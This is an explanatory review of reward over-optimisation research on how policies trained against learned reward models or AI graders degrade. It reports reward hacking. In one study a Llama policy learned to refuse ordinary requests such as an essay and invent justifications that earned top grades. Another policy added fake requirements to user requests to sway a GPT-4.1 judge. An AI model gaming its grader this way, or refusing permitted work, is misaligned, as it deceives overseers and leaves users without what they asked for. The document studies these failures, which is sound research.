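These are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are far more erratic. In one example from the paper, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model ranked "a sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a reference score of 0.48. With 100 answers, the reward model wrongly favoured a meaningless sentence about tornadoes, which it scored 0.90 and the reference model scored −0.34. With 30,000, it chose a definition of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a reference score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. That choice reflects an error by the grader as well as the reward model, so it appears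 in the curves as an improvement.

Since independent noise alone can't make the reference score fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping.

### The sizes of the reward model and the policy

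Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In the RL runs, $a$ was almost the same for every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. By the formula, this raises the peak and also moves it further out. (Ensembles, which combine several reward models, are another attempt to reduce the same errors.)

More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were close to guessing. Zhou and colleagues' reward model, which learned nothing useful from 1,000 prompts with plain labels, fits this pattern. Repeating the data barely helped. A reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons reached a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons reduced the loss to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different ones reduced it to 0.655.

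*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the size comparison with recent models on creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, supplied the labels and the reference score. The reward models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and read two stories before answering A or B. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories, the reward model picks a winner from each pair, and the policy trains on the result.

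Results for a 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as the reward model grew larger than the policy. The policies' ratings, on the Elo scale used in chess, averaged 1,467 at their five best checkpoints with a 4-billion-parameter reward model, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. Across all the combinations tested, doubling the reward model's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points, enough to win 69% of direct comparisons. That estimate comes from a sparse set of runs and applies to reward models that answer immediately. Among reward models that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one. Still, developers who can afford a reward model larger than the policy have good reason to use one.

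The evidence on policy size is less consistent. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and reference scores. When Raychev and colleagues used reasoning reward models, larger policies peaked much earlier than smaller ones. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion one near step 320, while the smaller ones were still close to their best at the end, around step 460. With reward models that answered immediately, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450.

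These results use different measures, steps and KL divergence. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have moved further by step 130, though in Gao and colleagues' runs the larger policy moved less in the same number of steps. Either way, it would be a mistake to tune the run length on a small policy and reuse it for a larger one.

### What the KL penalty can do

A coefficient on its own says little about how far a policy will move, because the effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the reward model's scores for the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The exact solution to the training objective then moves the average score up by $s^2/\tau$, at a KL divergence of

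$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{s^2}{2\tau^2}$$

With $s=0.5$, a coefficient of 0.1 stops the policy at 12.5 nats, 0.05 stops it at 50, and 0.01 would let it go to 1,250. Halving the coefficient quadruples the distance. Real scores are not exactly normal, especially at the extremes, but the formula explains why a coefficient that works with one reward model may have no effect with another. It also suggests that many small coefficients never limit the policy because the run ends before the policy reaches the stopping distance.

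GRPO changes this calculation because it divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, so every group ends up with a standard deviation of 1. DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.04 would then allow roughly 310 nats. The division also weakens the penalty when all the scores for a prompt are almost equal, which is when the penalty would be most useful. It should hold the policy in place, but the division scales the small differences in score up to full-sized advantages.

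Gao and colleagues found that the reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty coefficient. A run with a penalty stopped earlier on the same curve, so the effect on the reference score was the same as ending the run early. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and reference scores at the same distance. They warned that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings.

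Later experiments suggest that the penalty is more useful than earlier results implied. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small policies against reward models trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the policies' answers with reference answers. All runs used early stopping, so the penalty should have added nothing if it were only another form of early stopping.

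| Policy size | Win rate before RL | RL without a penalty | RL with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the penalty, because the researchers tried several coefficients and kept the best. But the gain of four to nine percentage points is consistent across sizes, and this setup is closer to current practice than the one from 2022.

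In a separate experiment on summaries, Ackermann and colleagues regularly replaced the reference model in the penalty with the current policy. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, this gave a better reference score at a given distance from the starting model than any fixed coefficient did. In theory, training to the optimum several times with these resets gives the same result as training once with a proportionally smaller coefficient. In practice the results differed, which means that how a policy changes during training matters as well as how far it ends up from the starting model.

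A penalty can also be too weak or too strong. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used Dr. GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise posts. With a coefficient of 0.001, the reference score collapsed. With 0.01, it peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. As the divergence grew, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers dropped towards 50%, the level of random guessing. Liu and colleagues found that some runs over-optimised at every coefficient they tried between 0.001 and 0.1.

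Raychev and colleagues varied the DPO coefficient that limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. The policy's best rating was about 378 with a coefficient of 0.1 and at least 1,122 with 0.002. Those runs lasted only 260 steps, which may have been too short for over-optimisation to appear.

The penalty therefore seems worth using with a learned reward model, mainly because it makes the policy change more slowly, which leaves more time to notice a problem. The developer should choose the coefficient by the KL divergence it produces, and should check whether the training software reports that divergence per token or for the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, 0.1 nats per token is 20 nats in total.

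### What more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the reference score, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\ln M$ sets the limit, so raising it requires more labels when $K$ exceeds $\ln M$ and more movement of the policy when $K$ is below $\ln M$.

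They prove this in a simplified model. A large collection of possible answers has true scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy receives the results of $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the scores or the prompt, and then picks a relevant answer.

One half of the proof concerns the KL budget. A general inequality limits how much the average of any quantity can rise when a distribution moves by $K$ nats. For normally distributed scores, it says that for every positive $t$ the gain is at most

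$$\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

The best choice is $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-16 comes close to this limit, which is about $1.9\sigma$ when $K=1.8$. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average $1.8\sigma$ above the mean.

The other half is that the number of labels limits how much the policy can gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. The policy can do no better than always choosing the best of the relevant answers. The highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean, so the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

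To show that a policy can get close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair, which uses all $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer that its KL budget allows. Since $\ln\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\ln M$, the policy falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$ when $M$ and $K$ are large. The same growth holds when the labels are noisy, because each answer's share of wins still gives nearly the right ranking.

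The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as both the grader and the reference. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each one, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the peak reference score. They then checked which function of $M$ best described these peaks. The results for the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model were as follows.

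| Shape of the curve | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² (1 is a perfect fit) | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |

This clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. It doesn't distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$, and with noisy labels $\ln M$ fitted this reward model very slightly better. For the two larger reward models with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better, with R² values of 0.989 and 0.972. Each fit used ten reward models. The true scores were not exactly normal, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions aren't exactly met.

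The experiment added comparisons only by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the apparent gain from more labels may therefore come from more varied prompts, and a developer who spreads 10,000 comparisons over 10,000 prompts could see a different curve.

For a developer buying labels, the law means steeply diminishing returns. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from 3.21 to 3.55, or 11%. At the six cents a pair that Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023, the first 30,000 cost $1,800 and the other 270,000 cost $16,200. The fitted curves have a free constant, so the improvement could be larger or smaller than 11%, but each further tenfold increase adds a little less than the one before. After a few tens of thousands of comparisons, a larger reward model or pairs from the policy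 itself may be a better use of the money. The law also treats the grader's judgements as correct, so it doesn't cover grader error.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers by $e^{r/\tau}$, and left policy training to future work. This matters most for the KL budget, which under their law is useful up to about $\ln M$. That is 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons, and each doubling of the labels adds only 0.7. But the policy that Ono and colleagues trained reached its best reference score near 100 nats, while even 2.3 million comparisons, the most they tried, would give a budget of only 14.6. The two results are compatible because reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also found that RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The law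 can help a developer decide how many labels to buy, but the KL limit for an RL run has to come from measurements of that run.

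## What happened when small models were trained against learned graders

Scaling laws predict roughly when a policy's outputs will start to get worse, but not what they will look like. Liu and colleagues ran the whole procedure with recent models, varied the reward model while keeping the grader fixed, and then read the policies' outputs. Their experiment tested unusually directly whether a reward model that matches the grader more closely produces a better policy.

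### One grader, many reward models

The grader, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned in writing about each output before giving it a grade from 0 to 9. The outputs came from the preference data of Tulu 3, an open project on post-training. The grading instructions included a rule to treat any output crafted to manipulate the score as very poor. Liu and colleagues added such safeguards after seeing outputs of this kind in preliminary runs.

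They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the grades. A Qwen3 model can answer at once or reason in writing first, so they could build two kinds of reward model from the same models. A direct reward model learned to output only the grade. A reasoning reward model first learned to imitate what gpt-oss-120b had written before each grade, and was then trained with reinforcement learning to reach the same grade. They trained reasoning models only up to 8 billion parameters because of the cost of training and running them.

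The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all already trained as assistants. They were trained further with GRPO on about 117,000 prompts absent from the reward models' training data, generating eight answers to each prompt. The reward was the reward model's expected score. At intervals during training, gpt-oss-120b itself graded the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts to provide the reference score.

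### Nearly equal agreement, opposite results

Before training, the Qwen3 models were poor substitutes for the grader. Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement with the grader, where 100 means identical grades and about 0 means agreement by chance. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 42 when it answered at once and 54 when it reasoned first. Training on the grades raised every model above 83 and left little difference between models that answered at once and those that reasoned first.

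| Reward model | Agreement with the grader | What happened to the grader's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, direct | 83.5 | Collapsed |
| 4B, direct | 87.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, direct | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Collapsed, but later and from a higher peak |
| 14B, direct, with a checklist for each prompt | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the grader's reasoning | 85.1 | Collapsed |
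| 8B, reasoning, never shown the grader's reasoning | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 1.7B, reasoning, trained on the grader's reasoning | 85.5 | Fell, but less severely |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the grader's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the grader's reasoning | 88.7 or 89.3 | Kept rising |

The paper gives two figures for the last model, 88.7 in a chart and 89.3 in its tables. The difference is too small to matter here.

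A developer choosing the reward model that agreed most often with the grader would have picked the 14-billion-parameter model with checklists, but the policies trained against it over-optimised. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on the grader's reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter model trained without it agreed with the grader about equally often (85.9 and 86.0) but had opposite effects on the policies. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the grader slightly less often than the direct model of the same size.

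Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples from the same source as the training data, whereas a long training run produces unfamiliar text.

### Direct reward models failed every time

All twelve combinations of four direct reward models and three policies ended in severe over-optimisation. Larger reward models generally delayed it and allowed a higher peak, as Gao and colleagues had found four years earlier with much older models. Increasing the reward model's size eightfold, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, did not prevent over-optimisation.

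A KL penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation either when Liu and colleagues tested it with the 14-billion-parameter reward model and the Llama policy. Ackermann and colleagues did get gains from combining a penalty with early stopping. The two results are compatible if the penalty improves the best checkpoint in some set-ups but doesn't stop over-optimisation when training continues.

### What the grader's reasoning contributed

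With the two larger reasoning reward models, the grader's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the fast rise began three or four days into training, and a developer with a smaller budget would have stopped before seeing it.

Reasoning alone was not enough. Reward models that developed their own reasoning through reinforcement learning, without imitating the grader's, failed in the same way as the direct ones. An untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring also helped little. Its scores for the policies soon rose, but the grader's scores showed only a limited improvement.

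Checklists did not replace the reasoning. In this test, gpt-oss-120b wrote a checklist of specific criteria for each prompt, and the direct 14-billion-parameter model received it both when learning to grade and when scoring the policies. The checklists raised an untrained model's agreement from 42 to 61, but they added only two points after training and did not stop the collapse.

Policies also over-optimised more severely when trained against an 8-billion-parameter reward model with low reasoning effort than against one with medium effort. On average, the grader scored both groups lower than the policies trained against the high-effort version.

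A likely explanation is that a direct reward model can match most grades by using surface features that usually accompany good answers. Those features stop predicting the grade once the policy starts writing a new kind of text. A model that has learned the grader's reasoning applies similar steps to any text, so its scores stay close to the grader's for longer. A checklist lists what to look for but doesn't show how the grader weighs those things. The reasoning also contains far more information than a single digit, so part of the benefit may come from having more training signal per example.

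Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with reward models that chose between two answers. The policy wrote eight answers, and each answer's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. This made training about six times slower, so they tried only one policy. The direct reward model matched the grader's choice 90.0% of the time and the reasoning one 94.8%. As before, the policy over-optimised when trained with the direct model, but earned high marks from the grader when trained with the reasoning model.

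### The policy had learned to deceive the grader

The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning reward model learned to refuse ordinary requests and invent justifications for refusing, yet the experiment looks like a success for reasoning reward models if judged only by the grader's scores.

In one of the 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected, the user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy didn't write one. In its written reasoning, the grader treated the policy's invented justification as genuine, found nothing adversarial, and gave the response the top grade of 9.

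In this example, the policy's reward at that stage of training was close to 9, as was the grader's score, so the reward-model error was close to zero. A careful person would score the answer near 0, because the user got nothing they asked for. Almost all of the nine-point overestimate was therefore grader error. With a direct reward model, a similar overestimate would have come mostly from reward-model error, because the grader scored those policies' final outputs very low.

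Training the reward model to copy the grader more accurately removed the copying error, but the policy could still exploit the grader's own errors. It also removed the gap between the reward model's score and the grader's score, which would have been a warning sign.

Changing the grader's instructions didn't help. Liu and colleagues altered the format and content of the prompt, described the pattern they had found, and added rules against it in the system prompt, which models are supposed to prioritise. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the pattern, even though OpenAI had trained it to resist this kind of manipulation.

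A different AI judge also failed. The Arena-Hard benchmark uses a language model, here GPT-4.1, to compare each answer with one from a baseline model instead of scoring answers one at a time. Its prompts differ from those in the training data. The scores below are adjusted for style, and the baseline model scores 50% by definition.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
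| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the reasoning model that compares answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the reasoning model that scores answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to match o3 on hard technical questions through the quality of its answers. The policy in the second row had learned another form of deception, adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and to mark down the other answer for not meeting them. Without the adjustment for style, this policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

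So a second language model is not automatically an independent check. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this result doesn't show whether another company's model would have done better. But *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports that errors did transfer between families of judges. Its experiment used prompted graders and mathematics problems, and the judge's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat.

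It is less clear how widespread the deception was among the other high-scoring policies. The count of 100 examples covers only one policy, and the two Qwen policies scored much lower on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the base models. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* summarises the result as high scores earned partly through adversarial outputs, which seems fair. Some of the slow early improvement may have been real, but nobody measured it except with language models.

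### Reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters

The direct reward models in that experiment had at most 14 billion parameters, so a much larger one might still work. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, part of NVIDIA's work on small reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained scalar reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters, on the same preferences. They then used each one to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

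About 46,000 of the 82,000 preference pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public sets of human preferences. The researchers constructed the other 36,000 or so so that the labels needed no AI grader. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote a prompt to be slightly off topic, and a stronger model answered the rewritten version. That answer was labelled worse than a weaker model's answer to the original prompt, so the reward model couldn't succeed on these pairs by preferring the more capable writer.

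The study can therefore show how size affects a reward model's errors, but not whether an AI grader's labels are good. Its main reference was an older version of Arena-Hard, in which a language model also judges the responses, using scores with and without an adjustment for length and formatting. Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on competition mathematics and programming problems, whose answers a program can check.

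The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best adjusted Arena-Hard score. With the 7-billion-parameter one, the raw and adjusted scores were far apart because the policy was raising its reward by writing longer answers, as the training curves showed. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest reward model. It also led to a score about three points higher on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, but that is only about one of the 30 problems. Programming results differed by less than a point. The smallest and largest reward models had similar RewardBench scores, 92.0% and 95.2%, despite the different behaviour they produced in training.

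Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model also tended to collapse, so the researchers tried to stabilise it. All three versions below used a small KL penalty.

| Version | Step of best checkpoint | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens in the batch | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6% |
| Loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2% |
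| The same, with rewards squeezed into the range −1 to 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2% |

Averaging within each answer helped here, possibly because the reward model overrated length. If so, long answers would get positive advantages, and averaging would weaken the push towards each of their tokens. Critics of GRPO point out that averaging can also let bad answers grow longer. The last change allowed 400 more steps and raised the raw score by two points, but the adjusted score and the mathematics result both fell slightly. The extra training seems to have improved little beyond the style of the answers.

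None of these measures was needed with the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a newer 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy's raw Arena-Hard score rose from 70.0 to 91.0. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems checked by tests, rose from 59.2% to 68.5%, although this stage of training included no programming prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the LiveCodeBench gain to shorter and less repetitive reasoning, which leaves more room to finish within the length limit. This gain is more convincing evidence that the learned reward improved the small model, because writing style doesn't affect whether code passes tests.

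This is consistent with the failures of the direct reward models in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the labels were different and training lasted only about 800 steps. The 72-billion-parameter model may have delayed over-optimisation past the end of the run rather than prevented it. Still, a reward model about nine times the size of the policy seems worth using for a run of that length if its labels are sound.

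### Gains checked against correct answers

In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using a larger Llama model as the teacher. They considered the teacher too unreliable to grade answers directly, so they based the grades on a vote among the teacher's answers.

The teacher answered each question many times with little randomness. If more than 70% of these attempts gave the same final answer, that answer was presumed correct. The small model first learned from the teacher's attempts that reached the presumed answer. It then wrote 30 answers of its own to each question, which counted as correct if they matched the presumed answer.

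The reward model started from the small model itself. It learned to score the small model's correct answers above its incorrect ones, and the teacher's correct answers above the small model's correct ones. The second rule was meant to favour sound reasoning over lucky guesses. The policy then trained with PPO on a reward that combined the reward model's score $r$ with the vote:

$$\tilde r=\begin{cases}-5 & \text{if the output contains no final answer}\\ \min(r,0) & \text{if the final answer differs from the vote}\\ r & \text{if the final answer matches the vote}\end{cases}$$

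The middle case limits over-optimisation because an answer that contradicts the vote can't receive a positive reward, however highly the reward model scores it. When the teacher's answers were too divided to produce a winner, the reward model's score applied without this cap.

The reference was accuracy against the true answers on three tests. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, GSM-Plus has altered versions of them, and MMLU-Pro has professional-level questions in many subjects. The table compares the small model before and after reinforcement learning.

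| Teacher and small model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B teaching 1B | 61.4% → 64.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 32.8% → 35.3% |
| 70B teaching 3B | 80.9% → 82.6% | 62.2% → 63.1% | 42.1% → 44.5% |
| 8B teaching 1B | 63.1% → 66.0% | 43.1% → 43.0% | 23.9% → 32.0% |
| 8B teaching 3B | 79.9% → 83.0% | 62.9% → 64.2% | 34.5% → 40.0% |

Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Most of the gains were only one to three points, but gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 81.0% for its 8-billion-parameter teacher, and matched the teacher on MMLU-Pro.

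The reward models behind these gains scored a correct answer from the small model above an incorrect one only 66 to 76% of the time. In seven of eight settings, they were better at telling the teacher's correct answers from the small model's correct answers, which suggests that they had partly learned to recognise the teacher's style. Without the vote, a policy might have learned to imitate that style instead of solving the problems.

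The vote can't explain all of the gains, because the largest came on MMLU-Pro with the 8-billion-parameter teacher, where nearly half of the questions had no reliable vote and were graded by the reward model alone. Zhang and colleagues think the small models had learned least from supervised training in that setting and so had the most room to improve.

They also compared sources of training data for the reward model. With the 70-billion-parameter teacher and the 1-billion-parameter policy, a reward model trained only on the teacher's answers raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.4 points, while one trained mainly on the policy's own answers raised it by 2.7 points. The two reward models had different training losses, so the data source may not account for all of the difference, but the result agrees with the other evidence for including the policy's outputs.

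An earlier experiment used AI grades in the more usual way and checked the result by running code. In *Applying RLAIF for Code Generation with API-usage in Lightweight LLMs*, Dutta, Mahinder and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-large (780 million parameters) to write short Python programs that download and run AI models. Running thousands of these programs during training would have taken too many resources, so they needed a reward that didn't require running them.

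For each instruction, the small model wrote two programs. GPT-3.5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether its syntax was correct and whether it defined all its variables, and the program with more "yes" answers was preferred. A reward model built on the small model learned these preferences, and PPO then trained the small model using the reward model's scores.

The researchers had the resources to run the programs once, at the end. The share that ran rose from 23.4% to 27.9%. A 7-billion-parameter model from earlier work reached 26.9%, though its developers had focused on producing the right call to an AI model rather than a complete program. The share of correct calls, measured separately, barely changed, from 73.0% to 73.6%. The policy therefore mostly learned to write programs that don't crash, which several of the eight questions covered.

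The result is modest, but the design is sound. Whether a program runs doesn't depend on GPT-3.5's grade, so a policy that had only learned to get higher grades would have shown no gain. However, a program that runs can still do the wrong thing, and the paper reports only the final model, so it doesn't show whether longer training would have made the programs worse.

### Gains that only language models confirmed

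In November 2023, Zhu, Frick and colleagues released *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, one of the first well-known small chat models trained this way. They used GPT-4 to rank the answers in their dataset. According to The Decoder, a news site, the dataset held 183,000 prompts and 3.8 million comparisons. That is about 21 comparisons per prompt, the number of pairs among seven answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings, and trained a policy of the same size against it.

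| Test | Judged by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | GPT-4 | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval | A language model | 88.5% | 92.0% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | Answer key | 64.3% | 63.9% |

The model scored higher on MT-Bench than any other at the time except OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels, so the gain doesn't show whether people would have preferred the new answers. The knowledge test doesn't show this either, since training on preferences adds few facts, but the result suggests that the policy lost little knowledge. According to the model card, outputs can occasionally be verbose.

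Researchers still report successes on this kind of evidence. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained using language models as judges that could consult a reference answer. These policies scored 74.1% and 58.7% on Arena-Hard, about as well as policies trained with fine-tuned reward models. Both scores are lower than the one Liu and colleagues' Llama policy received for creative writing by refusing to write, so they need support from human readers or from tests with known answers. The method may well be good, and a reference answer should make a judge harder to fool.

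## When the larger model's own grades are wrong

In several experiments from 2026, a prompted language model scored the policy's answers directly, without a reward model, so any gap between the reward and the intended quality came from the grader.

### Small policies and prompted graders on school mathematics

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Both had already been trained on 2,000 worked solutions, and they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The grader received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and judged whether the final answer was right. The reward was higher when the grader gave "Yes" a higher probability relative to "No".

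The experiments paired eight graders of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the two policies in 12 combinations, and all but one grader was at least as large as its policy. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps.

Two measures describe each grader. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the grader scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two answers are usually to different problems. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. For each pairing, Haosen Wang set the acceptance cut-off before training, at the score that 80% of correct answers reached.

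| Grader | Policy | AUC before training | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 | Held-out answers accepted, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
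| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 54% → 91% |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
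| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 61% → 47% | Not logged | 55% → 99% |

In all 11 pairings where acceptance was recorded, the graders accepted more of the held-out answers, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. The largest average gain in accuracy at any checkpoint was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error for 200 problems. These runs therefore lack the early stage of ordinary over-optimisation, in which quality rises before it falls. Stopping early would have prevented the losses but would not have produced a detectable gain.

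A control run used the same recipe but rewarded true correctness. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), while the smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The graders' errors therefore explain the larger policy's missing improvement, but the recipe may have been too short for any reward to help the smaller one.

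### Why accuracy seemed to rise during training

The training answers would have made a developer more hopeful. Their accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, including from 23% to 47% for the smaller policy with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader.

The two measurements differ because the policy samples its training answers at random, according to its own probabilities, while the held-out test uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Suppose the greedy answer to a problem is correct, but the policy produces a correct answer only 40% of the time when sampling. If training raises that share to 80%, accuracy on sampled answers doubles because the policy has become more consistent, but it hasn't solved any new problem and its greedy answer stays the same.

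To check this, Haosen Wang measured sampled and greedy accuracy on the same held-out problems after 50 steps. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen grader, the larger policy gained 23 points on sampled answers and 3.5 on greedy ones, and the interval for the greedy gain included zero. The three other rising pairings he checked showed the same pattern, as did the runs rewarded for true correctness. Sharper sampling is therefore a normal early effect of this recipe. It is somewhat useful for a model that samples its answers in use, but it can hide that the policy is learning nothing else from the grader.

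### What the graders accepted

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28. It then added 5, 8 and 28 and wrote 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader gave this solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

Most of the accepted errors were of this ordinary kind. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the automatic check marked wrong, 127 used a wrong plan, such as one with a missing step, 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a number or relation. The answers were fluent and confidently worded, and in most pairings they were shorter than the wrong answers that the grader rejected. They contained nothing like the invented rules that misled gpt-oss-120b. The graders had accepted some such answers before training, and reinforcement learning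 then favoured the wrong answers that they accepted.

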